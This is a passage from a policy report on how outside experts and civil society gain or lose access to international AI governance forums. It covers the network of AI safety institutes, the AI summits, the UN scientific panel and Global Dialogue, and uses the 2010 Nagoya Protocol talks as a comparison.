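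The delegates' home ministries probably explain the difference. Verfassungsblog complained that many delegates were economic officials who handled their countries' positions on the EU's AI Act, rather than the human rights specialists the Council of Europe usually attracts. If so, the drafting group most lacked expertise in human rights law, which many of the excluded observers had. Officials who regulate markets routinely talk to companies but may seldom meet a human rights lawyer.

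Research groups are in a weaker position than companies. A university laboratory that has found a flaw in a widely used system may have no contact at any ministry and no commercial reason to pay for one. Such a laboratory is also the kind of outsider best able to correct a company that wrongly says a proposed safety test is impossible.

In the cyber talks, vetoes can also hurt governments that did not cast them. An American security company that Russia keeps out of the UN can still brief the US government, but a small state with no such company at home loses a chance to hear from it and may depend on what larger governments choose to share. At the Mechanism's first session, African and Pacific states asked for more help building their own expertise. These states have the most to gain from hearing outside specialists at the UN, but the objection rule lets another government decide which ones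 they hear.

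## The international network of AI safety institutes

Government bodies known as AI safety institutes do much of the work on how to test advanced AI systems, outside treaty talks. Ten members compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The official accounts of its meetings include no mention of rules of procedure or observer status. Outsiders attend when a member government invites them.

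### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the last member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy are still linked to the Network through the EU. China had attended the first AI summit but was "notable by its absence" from the Network, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. In *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary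 of State Blinken Announce* (2024), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, Raimondo spoke of coordination with "allies and like-minded partners". None of these announcements includes an application process for other countries.

The first meeting covered fake images and other synthetic content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. The United States took the chair. Members still had to discuss the Network's governance, structure and how often to meet, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

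According to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, nobody had decided who would chair the Network between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. The UK replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Members met in Canada in July and agreed to keep working together despite diverging national approaches, according to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. In December, in San Diego, they confirmed the Network's new name and a focus on the science of measurement, and the UK became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

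In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The agreed points are mostly uncontroversial, for example that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. The open questions are harder, and include what to publish, what to prioritize when money is short, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

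The Network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is written for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a post on an open question in AI measurement.

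### Who gets into the room

The San Francisco meeting was mainly for technical experts from the members' institutes. The US commerce and state departments, which hosted it, planned to invite outside experts "to join portions of the event", according to the Commerce Department's longer version of the announcement. Outsiders could therefore attend only the parts the hosts chose.

Official accounts of the Network's main meetings describe the guests differently each time.

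| Meeting | Outsiders mentioned | Published |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | AI developers, academics, civil society, scientists from governments outside the Network | Mission statement, statement on risk assessment, first joint test |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | None | Research agenda on AI-generated content, third joint test |
| San Diego, December 2025 | Researchers, industry, "other technical organizations" | Agreed points and open questions, two months later |
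| Seoul, July 2026 | Industry leaders, civil society organisations | Best-practice document |

The 2025 accounts do not mention civil society, but the 2026 accounts do. This does not prove that anyone excluded it. Vancouver was a meeting of directors, and the "other technical organizations" in San Diego may have included non-profits that test models. But none of these accounts gives a guest list, an agenda or the criteria for invitations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the guest list got shorter or press officers just described it differently. Even members don't always appear in these accounts. The Australian Department of Industry does not list Kenya, the only African member, among those represented in Vancouver.

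Since 2025 the Network has held its main meetings alongside big machine-learning conferences. This is more convenient for computer scientists who already attend the conferences than for human rights lawyers, who would have to make a separate trip. In the week of the Seoul conference, the Korean institute also helped organise a two-day public forum, which participants had to apply and be approved to attend, according to Luma's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security*. The organisers did not describe it as a Network meeting.

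### Speaking, drafts and records

Guests have been able to speak at the Network's meetings. In San Francisco the Network planned to ask them how to put its approach to risk assessment into practice, and the five open questions came out of discussions with industry in San Diego. That is more than most observers get at the climate talks. It is unclear how much guests could contribute in Seoul, because UK AISI writes that members gathered alongside companies and civil society but describes only what the members discussed.

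Some outsiders have worked on the tests. Australia's part of the third joint exercise, on AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, drew on the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and a university institute in Sydney. This resembles the way some campaigners and companies join national climate delegations. The route is open only to experts whose government belongs to the Network and invites them.

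Outsiders seem to have had the least access to drafts. The introduction to the best-practice document credits the work of Network members and mentions no public comment period. The drafters consulted many of the document's sources on 27 March 2026, according to its bibliography, so they were at work at least three months before publication. The February list gave outsiders a rough idea of what was coming, but it included no request for comments and no deadline.

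However, the document builds mainly on American guidance that did go out for comment. CAISI released its draft on automated evaluations before the Network published its February list, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). An outside evaluator could therefore influence the Network's text indirectly by commenting on the American draft, but CAISI had no duty to pass those comments on to the other nine members.

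The Network is much better at publishing test results, and has released findings from all three joint tests. The first, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, found that small differences in method can change the results. The second involved ten languages, and the Korean slides list subjective grading and imperfect translation among the lessons. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to both later reports, and anyone can reuse the methods.

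The official accounts of the meetings are short summaries. UK AISI reports that participants in San Diego could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, but it does not say who took which position. If members rejected a guest's suggestion, people outside the meeting would not know.

### Rights and invitations

Observers at a treaty body can lose their right to attend if proceedings break down, but when Russia attacked that right at the weapons convention, other governments publicly defended it. A group that isn't invited to a Network meeting has no rule to cite. The host doesn't have to give a reason, and the other members may not notice the group's absence.

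Access by invitation has one advantage over access by right. No government can hold up a Network meeting by refusing to confirm the rules on observers, because the Network apparently has none. One state's objection can keep an organisation out of the UN cyber talks, whereas a Network host can simply invite it. Access then depends largely on the host, and hosts change. CAISI wrote that its participation aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A host in Seoul or London might choose its guests according to other priorities.

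Groups can also lose access when the Network stops working on their subject, even if nobody decides to exclude them. In 2024 its research agenda on synthetic content covered fraud and child sexual abuse imagery, and called for work by social scientists and humanities scholars as well as engineers. The Knight Foundation, a private charity, committed $3 million to research on synthetic content. The Network's 2026 papers are about evaluation methods. A child-protection group with good reason to attend in San Francisco would have found little to discuss in Seoul.

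*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that the British institute's change of name removed civil society's concerns from its scope. The Network's change of name is weaker evidence of such a shift, because official accounts of the Vancouver meeting, held under the old name, mention no civil society, while those of the Seoul meeting do.

The narrower remit may also have kept the United States involved, though no official account gives this as the reason. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary told CAISI to concentrate on the security of AI systems and on helping industry write voluntary standards, and a network about measurement fits those tasks. If members narrowed the remit for that reason, they made a trade much like the one over companies in the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

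*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is more pessimistic, arguing that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". UK AISI's list of participants in the third test does omit the United States. But CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, and its guidance became the main basis of the Network's first document. The United States seems to have kept its influence over the methods while doing less of the shared testing.

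### What has to stay private

The case for a closed network is strongest for test material. Institutes check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a full account of which questions and techniques worked would help an attacker. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for reports that others can understand and trust. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would still withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets, along with methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

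Publishing questions also spoils a test, because the next model may learn the answers in training. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a 200-question test without having seen the questions. If 50 questions have leaked and the model gets all of them right, it scores 50 plus 40% of the other 150, or 110 out of 200, which is 55% instead of 40%. The best-practice document therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private.

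Institutes also need the companies' cooperation. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), leading developers trust the British institute enough to let it help test models before release. Companies might share less if competitors or campaigners sat in on discussions of the results. Even members may not see everything other members know. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) makes a "tentative proposal" about what those two institutes should pass on to the rest of the Network.

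But these reasons justify hiding data and results, not a discussion of how to choose a test or report its uncertainty. The Network's first document is mainly about running existing tests, many of them public. It leaves out most of the sensitive subjects, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. UK AISI itself wrote in February that the tension over disclosure probably matters less for public tests. So the Network had little security reason to keep this draft private. It will have a stronger reason to do so with its next guidance, which is to focus on agents.

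NIST, the American institute's parent agency, already has a written entry rule for outsiders. Its AI consortium takes letters of interest from any organisation with relevant technical abilities and admits those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026). One of the consortium's six task groups works on chemical and biological security. The consortium is a national body, and NIST wants it to promote American technology, so it is a poor model for a neutral international forum. But it shows that an agency can work on sensitive subjects and still tell outsiders how to apply.

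### The case for a fixed role

Third-party evaluators have the most obvious claim to access, since the Network wrote its guidance for them. The guidance acknowledges that they are often short of money but does not specify which steps they should prioritize when they are. People who run tests on small budgets probably know more about setting those priorities than government institute staff.

The document still drew on plenty of outside knowledge, and its bibliography includes work by many academics, the research organisation RAND, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Experts can be read without having a seat, as defenders of the present arrangement can fairly say. But experts whose work is cited cannot correct a misreading before the guidance comes out, and what evaluators have learned in practice but not published isn't cited at all.

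The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, but only one member is African and none is Latin American. In their 2024 mission statement, they said they wanted to share the benefits of AI among countries "at all stages of development". A government outside the Network could supply native speakers to check translations and grading, both of which caused problems in the second joint test, but has no regular way to offer them.

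Two statements in late 2026 addressed part of this problem. Leaders from five of the Network's ten members signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". In November, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results more accessible across regions. Its signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

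Only four Network members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed the Paris text, so it does not commit the whole Network. The text also deals mainly with what countries receive. Sierra Leone, which signed it, may one day be able to look up how another country tested a model, but it would still have no say in which tests the institutes develop.

A fixed role would have drawbacks. Somebody would have to choose which evaluators and countries got seats, and the largest companies and testing firms would be the best prepared to apply. Governments might also insist on a right to object to individual applicants, as they did in the cyber talks. Members can already work in smaller groups, as Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) did after the third joint test, when they ran their own study of how agents mishandle sensitive data. If the Network's meetings became crowded, more work might move into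 pairs like this.

### From agreed practice to standard

The Network is only partly comparable to treaty talks because it adopts no binding text. A country left out of its meetings does not risk new obligations, as a small WTO member does. It can ignore the Network's guidance, but it also has no closing plenary in which to object, and no vote or veto to trade for a change in the wording.

Agreed practices can still become standards. Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) listed standards among its proposed priorities for the Network and suggested that members build consensus on the safety frameworks companies publish. *Signals in the Noise* describes the institutes as well placed to shape international testing standards because they combine technical expertise with government authority.

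The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to demonstrate that their evaluations are valid and their results reproducible, and the Network's document cites this requirement in a footnote. Companies and regulators deciding what counts as a valid evaluation may well turn to the document, since ten Network members, including the EU, have agreed to it. Australia has already republished it for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. So far as these texts show, no regulator has made it compulsory, but evaluators will find it hard to ignore if their clients ask for it.

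Outsiders may get another chance to comment if a standards body takes up the guidance. By then, institutes and companies may have used its definitions for years and built their software around them. A government without an institute is especially likely to adopt the methods unchanged, because it has nobody to write an alternative.

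## AI summits and the UN dialogue on AI

The Network of AI safety institutes grew out of the AI summits, a series of meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Each summit ends with a non-binding declaration. The series has no permanent secretariat and no rules of procedure, so the host government decides whom to invite and which sessions to close. The summits have grown since Bletchley, which had about 150 guests, and members of the public could attend the one in New Delhi. However, governments still seem to write the declarations among themselves.

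### Four summits

Britain invited about 30 governments to Bletchley, including China's, along with AI companies, researchers and a few civil society groups. On the opening day it published the Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU. Officials had therefore finished the text before the discussions began, and the experts attending had no chance to change it. On the second day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met a smaller group of governments and company executives. At that meeting, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models. China had signed the declaration but was not part of this agreement.

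The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea held in May 2024. The leaders met by video link, with some executives taking part. Ministers met in Seoul the next day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a broader statement. China attended but did not sign. Most of the smaller group then formed the Network. Governments that were not in the small meeting at Bletchley lost little that day, but they were much less likely to be in the Network a year later.

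France, with India as co-chair, brought more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It also set up a steering committee and working groups that included outside organisations. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues write in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) that these groups varied in impact and that access to the main summit was restricted. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

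India went further in February 2026. Before the New Delhi summit, it ran working groups and gave accreditation to events hosted by outside organisations. It also put civil society sessions on the main programme. But civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. More than 90 countries signed the declaration, this time including the United States.

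| Summit | Who could attend | Restricted part | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Invited governments, companies, researchers, few civil society groups | Smaller meeting on the second day | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Invited governments, companies, some experts | Leaders' session by video link | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU |
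| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 invited guests | Main summit | About 60, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Invited guests and the public | Day of the prime minister's speech | More than 90 countries, with the US and China |

No host seems to have published a draft declaration for comment. Outsiders gained entry to the venue and chances to speak on panels, but not access to the draft text or a record of who asked for what, which would have helped them most with the declaration. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which hosts invite civil society to speak at more and more sessions but largely keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

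### Did the refusals in Paris change the next text?

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, though neither complained about how France had prepared it. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. Both governments had been able to negotiate over the text, so taking part in drafting does not guarantee agreement. Journalists obtained a draft shortly before the leaders met, which let campaigners criticise it in the press but gave them no formal way to propose changes.

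Consultations around the New Delhi summit were wider than those around the Paris summit, but this does not show that the refusals to sign changed how governments prepare these texts. France had already used working groups before anyone refused, so India was extending an existing practice, and it had its own reason to do so as the first developing country to host a summit. Hickok and colleagues found that the broader participation in New Delhi did little to connect discussions among academics and civil society to decisions on the main outcomes.

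The declaration's content better explains why the United States signed. It focuses on sovereignty, wider access to AI resources and support for local innovation. Hickok and colleagues point out that it falls short on human rights and has no way to track whether governments keep their voluntary commitments. They also note that the White House and American AI companies increasingly use the words "democracy" and "sovereignty" to promote their products. A government that dislikes regulation gives up very little by signing such a text. Governments made a similar trade when they weakened the Council of Europe's AI treaty, partly to keep the United States involved. Washington may also have had diplomatic reasons to oblige India, and two summits are too few to separate these explanations.

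### Satellite events and company executives

The largest organised effort to bring outside experts to New Delhi was MAP-AI (Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance). The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors, ran it with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Hickok and colleagues work for these organisations, so they know the summits well but have an interest in more access for groups like theirs.

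MAP-AI held two meetings during summit week. On 16 February close to 300 academics and civil society participants met for private discussions. The next day more than 400 people from over 55 countries attended a public event that the summit recognised as an official satellite, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Phase One* (2026). The project also paid for four dozen experts from developing countries to travel to Delhi, which partly addressed the funding problem that keeps poorer organisations out of the climate talks. Although the organisers campaign for open meetings, they held the first day in private, presumably because they too wanted to speak freely.

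Officials from India, Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany, Kenya and South Africa attended the public event, as did Amazon, Anthropic and Google, according to CADE's *Multistakeholder AI governance event held in New Delhi*. Those seven countries are less than 8% of the declaration's signatories, though the list of attendees may be incomplete, and the officials who came were not necessarily the ones negotiating. Timing was a bigger obstacle, because recommendations from a meeting on 17 February could hardly change a declaration due within days. MAP-AI had tried to start earlier. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* lists preparatory events in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, Barcelona and Geneva, but without a published draft, participants had to guess what governments were discussing.

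The experts may not have lost much by missing the drafting. Global Partners Digital, a British NGO that took part, wrote in *Reflections from MAP-AI* (2026) that AI governance no longer lacks principles and that the main difficulty is putting them into practice. If so, outside experts would do better to spend their time checking what governments and companies do after a summit. They would have to organise this themselves, because nobody tracks commitments from one summit to the next.

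Company executives have had better access than civil society. Some joined the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul, and Hickok and colleagues describe the lasting image of New Delhi as the Indian prime minister holding hands with mostly American technology executives, all of them men. Governments have a reason to invite executives, since companies have to carry out promises about testing their own models, which 16 companies made in Seoul. Security around heads of state might explain why hosts limit numbers on the leaders' day, but not why they find room for executives and not for a few researchers who could question what the executives say.

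### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and expects to spend nearly six million francs. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will be responsible for meeting the summit's goals. The government has promised that sponsors will have no influence.

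Swiss officials have raised expectations about access. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes on behalf of about 40 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Two days later, a foreign ministry adviser said Switzerland wanted to involve outsiders from the start and work through existing communities instead of creating new ones. The announced plans do not cover who will draft a declaration or whether anyone else will see it in time to comment. Hickok and colleagues warn that fewer people from developing countries may take part in Geneva without a dedicated effort to include them, and doubt that the summit will keep India's focus on those countries' concerns.

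### The International AI Safety Report

Experts can also reach negotiators through what governments read before a meeting. At Bletchley, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair a report on what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. Under the rules in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording, and the writers should record disagreement among experts.

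According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, governments take part through an advisory panel of nominees from the 30 countries invited to Bletchley, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies). For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel gave only technical feedback. A government can therefore tell the chair that a passage is wrong, but it cannot block it, as it could a treaty clause under consensus. This protects the science from political bargaining, but it also means that a government has agreed to nothing in the report and can ignore it at the next summit.

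Each edition of the International AI Safety Report has come out just before a summit. The interim version appeared four days before Seoul, the first full report 12 days before Paris and the second 13 days before New Delhi. That is too late to influence a declaration that officials have been negotiating for weeks, unless they already know what the report will contain. The advisory panel probably makes the timing workable, because its members comment on the content before publication and promote the findings in their own countries. An expert outside the project can influence the report if the chair recruits them or the writers cite their work. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

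The best evidence of the report's influence comes from a discussion that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, organised in July 2026 under rules that keep speakers anonymous. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion. Participants noted that the report's main risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. This is only suggestive, because Chinese lawmakers could have taken the categories from other research. But China has a nominee on the advisory panel and no seat in the Network, so the report is one of the few places where Chinese and American experts comment on the same text about AI safety.

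The arrangement depends heavily on one government and one chair. Britain provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for it, according to the UK government (2025).

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN used a more elaborate process to choose its experts. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 to the Assembly.

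The United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and asked for a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Under the rules of the UN cyber talks, either objection could have kept somebody out. The Assembly instead voted on the whole list, so no single state could remove an expert it disliked.

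During the negotiations, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted some administrative guidance from governments and a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Both positions are understandable. A government with few AI researchers of its own might trust the panel more if it had a say in who sat on it.

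The panel presents a report each year at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its co-chairs can discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue, and its full report is due in 2027. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The two channels for experts therefore overlap, although Bengio does not have the final say at the UN.

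Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not yet shown that it is independent. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, and it did not publish its members' interests. It also presented a broad consensus while noting that no member endorsed every point, so readers cannot tell where the experts disagreed. They add that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish meeting summaries and its replies to outside experts, which would give people outside the 40-member panel a better way to correct mistakes.

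The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That is probably wise for a panel the United States already opposes, but it limits how much the panel can help experts excluded from drafting. A panel that only summarises the evidence on AI testing cannot point out that a particular clause would make tests useless.

### The first Global Dialogue

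Governments drafted the resolution that set up the panel and the Dialogue more openly than any summit declaration. They consulted outsiders separately, on 18 February 2025, the day before one of their own meetings, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), but they also published successive drafts. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* compares the 24 June draft with the previous one. The Assembly adopted the resolution nine weeks after the 24 June draft, following at least one more revision, so an expert who spotted a problem had time to write to a delegation.

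The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN members could take part, and organisations could attend if they were accredited and registered. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, so independent researchers without an institution were shut out. The UN streamed the event. It planned for one government representative and one person from outside government to co-chair each thematic session, a larger role than observers get at the climate talks or in Geneva's weapons conferences.

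Reported attendance ranges from 2,200, the figure one co-chair gave just after the event, to more than 4,200, the figure from the EU's diplomatic service. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants from 163 country delegations and over 1,000 organisations. Whichever figure is right, few participants could speak. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by eTrade for all, includes a timetable that gave governments two hours in the opening high-level debate and everyone else one. At two minutes each, an hour is enough for 30 speakers, or 3% of 1,000 organisations. The thematic sessions offered more chances to speak, but speakers had to sign up beforehand, and at least two sessions ran at the same time.

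Written comments reached further, with the co-chairs receiving more than 1,500 submissions over six months. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. Observers at the Glasgow climate conference, by contrast, were mostly Western. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta found it unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions.

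In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the event's co-chairs but found few opportunities for direct exchange with governments. They asked the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly, announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, help people from developing countries get visas, and let those who could not speak contribute in another way. At a separate meeting on 8 July, some organisations described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the co-chairs, acknowledged there that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

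The General Assembly had asked the two co-chairs, López and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to write a summary themselves. Governments did not negotiate it line by line, so no state could block it and no closed-door talks were needed to finish it. However, the summary commits no government to anything, and outsiders depended on the co-chairs' judgement about what to include. In their report of 31 July, the coalitions asked for the summary to call for bans on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, and to adopt a precautionary approach. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: the benefits of AI, unequal access to it, the need for cooperation, and human rights and the protection of children. Neither of the coalitions' requests is among them.

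The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder to keep open. The founding resolution requires its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. The co-chairs must take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but the resolution does not give those stakeholders a place in the consultations. Once governments have to agree on a text, they will have the usual reasons to exclude others, and how open the process stays may depend a good deal on whether the co-chairs publish drafts, as the UN did in 2025.

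### Talks among a few governments

While the UN was trying to include everyone, the most powerful governments held smaller meetings. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt attended the summit as partner countries. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues see both as signs that corporate leaders now take part directly in international discussions of AI.

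The United States and China have each formed a group. The American one, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals, and had 24 signatories after a meeting in June. China got 29 countries to sign an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, with no Western members and few African ones, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. Governments chose to join these groups, as they do in plurilateral trade talks, but the groups may still settle questions about trade in AI that matter to countries in neither.

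The smallest group includes only the United States and China. Their senior economic officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House four days later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on what they call "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a state media report in China Daily, described the New York exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which gives outsiders almost no information about what either side proposed.

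There is a strong case for privacy when two rivals want to warn each other about a dangerous failure, because they will have to describe weaknesses in their own systems and would not do this in front of an audience. The case is weaker for the rest of the agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Network works on the same subject. The United States belongs to the Network and China does not, so the other nine members may learn what the two largest AI powers think about testing only if American officials choose to tell them.

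## Procedures that keep expert input when rooms close

A chair who closes a meeting to observers can still publish the draft, answer written comments or keep a few seats for people from outside government. These measures reduce delegates' privacy by different amounts, and some need a rule that a single state could block. Two environmental negotiations went as far as seating outsiders with the delegates, and both produced a treaty.

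### The Nagoya Protocol

The Nagoya Protocol aims to give countries a fair share of the benefits from the use of their plants, animals and microbes in research and industry. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, then 193, adopted it in October 2010.

Negotiators first tried a round table with limited seats in Cali, Colombia, in March 2010. Arguments about procedure kept the group from negotiating the text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–28 March 2010* (2010). The talks broke down over compliance one Friday night, which led representatives of the regional groups to meet in private the next evening, and the round table stopped work, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 27 March 2010* (2010).

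The co-chairs, Timothy Hodges of Canada and Fernando Casas of Colombia, revived the format in Montreal in July. Each of the five UN regions had five seats. Indigenous and local communities, civil society, industry and public research had two each, which gave people from outside government eight of about 35 seats. Groups could change their speakers freely, and everyone registered for the meeting could watch, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–16 July 2010* (2010).

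On the second day, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity complained that its members could not take part fully. Hodges returned to an earlier practice that let indigenous representatives propose wording if at least one party endorsed it. The forum then asked for the preamble to mention the UN declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, and the EU supported this with a qualification. The passage was still in brackets when the week ended, but the final preamble mentions the declaration.

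Governments had the final say on every clause and closed some meetings to everyone else. On the last two days in Montreal, regional representatives met privately to work out which disputes to settle first. In Nagoya in October, one group on compliance admitted only parties, and delegations held one-to-one "confessional" meetings, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010).

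With the talks deadlocked on the second-last day, the Japanese presidency called a private meeting of the EU, Norway, Brazil and Namibia, which spoke for the African countries. Chee (2010) points out in *Mixed reactions on new access and benefit sharing treaty* that a group of Asia-Pacific developing countries was not represented, although it had been among the most active negotiators. The meeting's proposal failed to win general support. After another night of consultations, Japan circulated its own compromise, and its environment minister, Ryu Matsumoto, met the regional groups to persuade them to accept it. Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela put their objections on record but did not block the protocol.

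China, India, Malaysia and Nepal had argued for sharing the benefits of traditional knowledge that is already public, such as old medicinal recipes. A clause on this stayed in the draft until late on 28 October. Access to the private meeting might not have saved it, because developed countries also rejected a final compromise proposed by China.

When the climate talks shut observers out in 2015, ECO cited Nagoya as a negotiation that had involved stakeholders "through the entire process". That was an exaggeration, given the parties-only group and the private meeting. But observers were present for much of the line-by-line drafting, and Chee notes that parties had already agreed on much of the text before the Japanese presidency took over. Japan mostly had to choose among words already in brackets.

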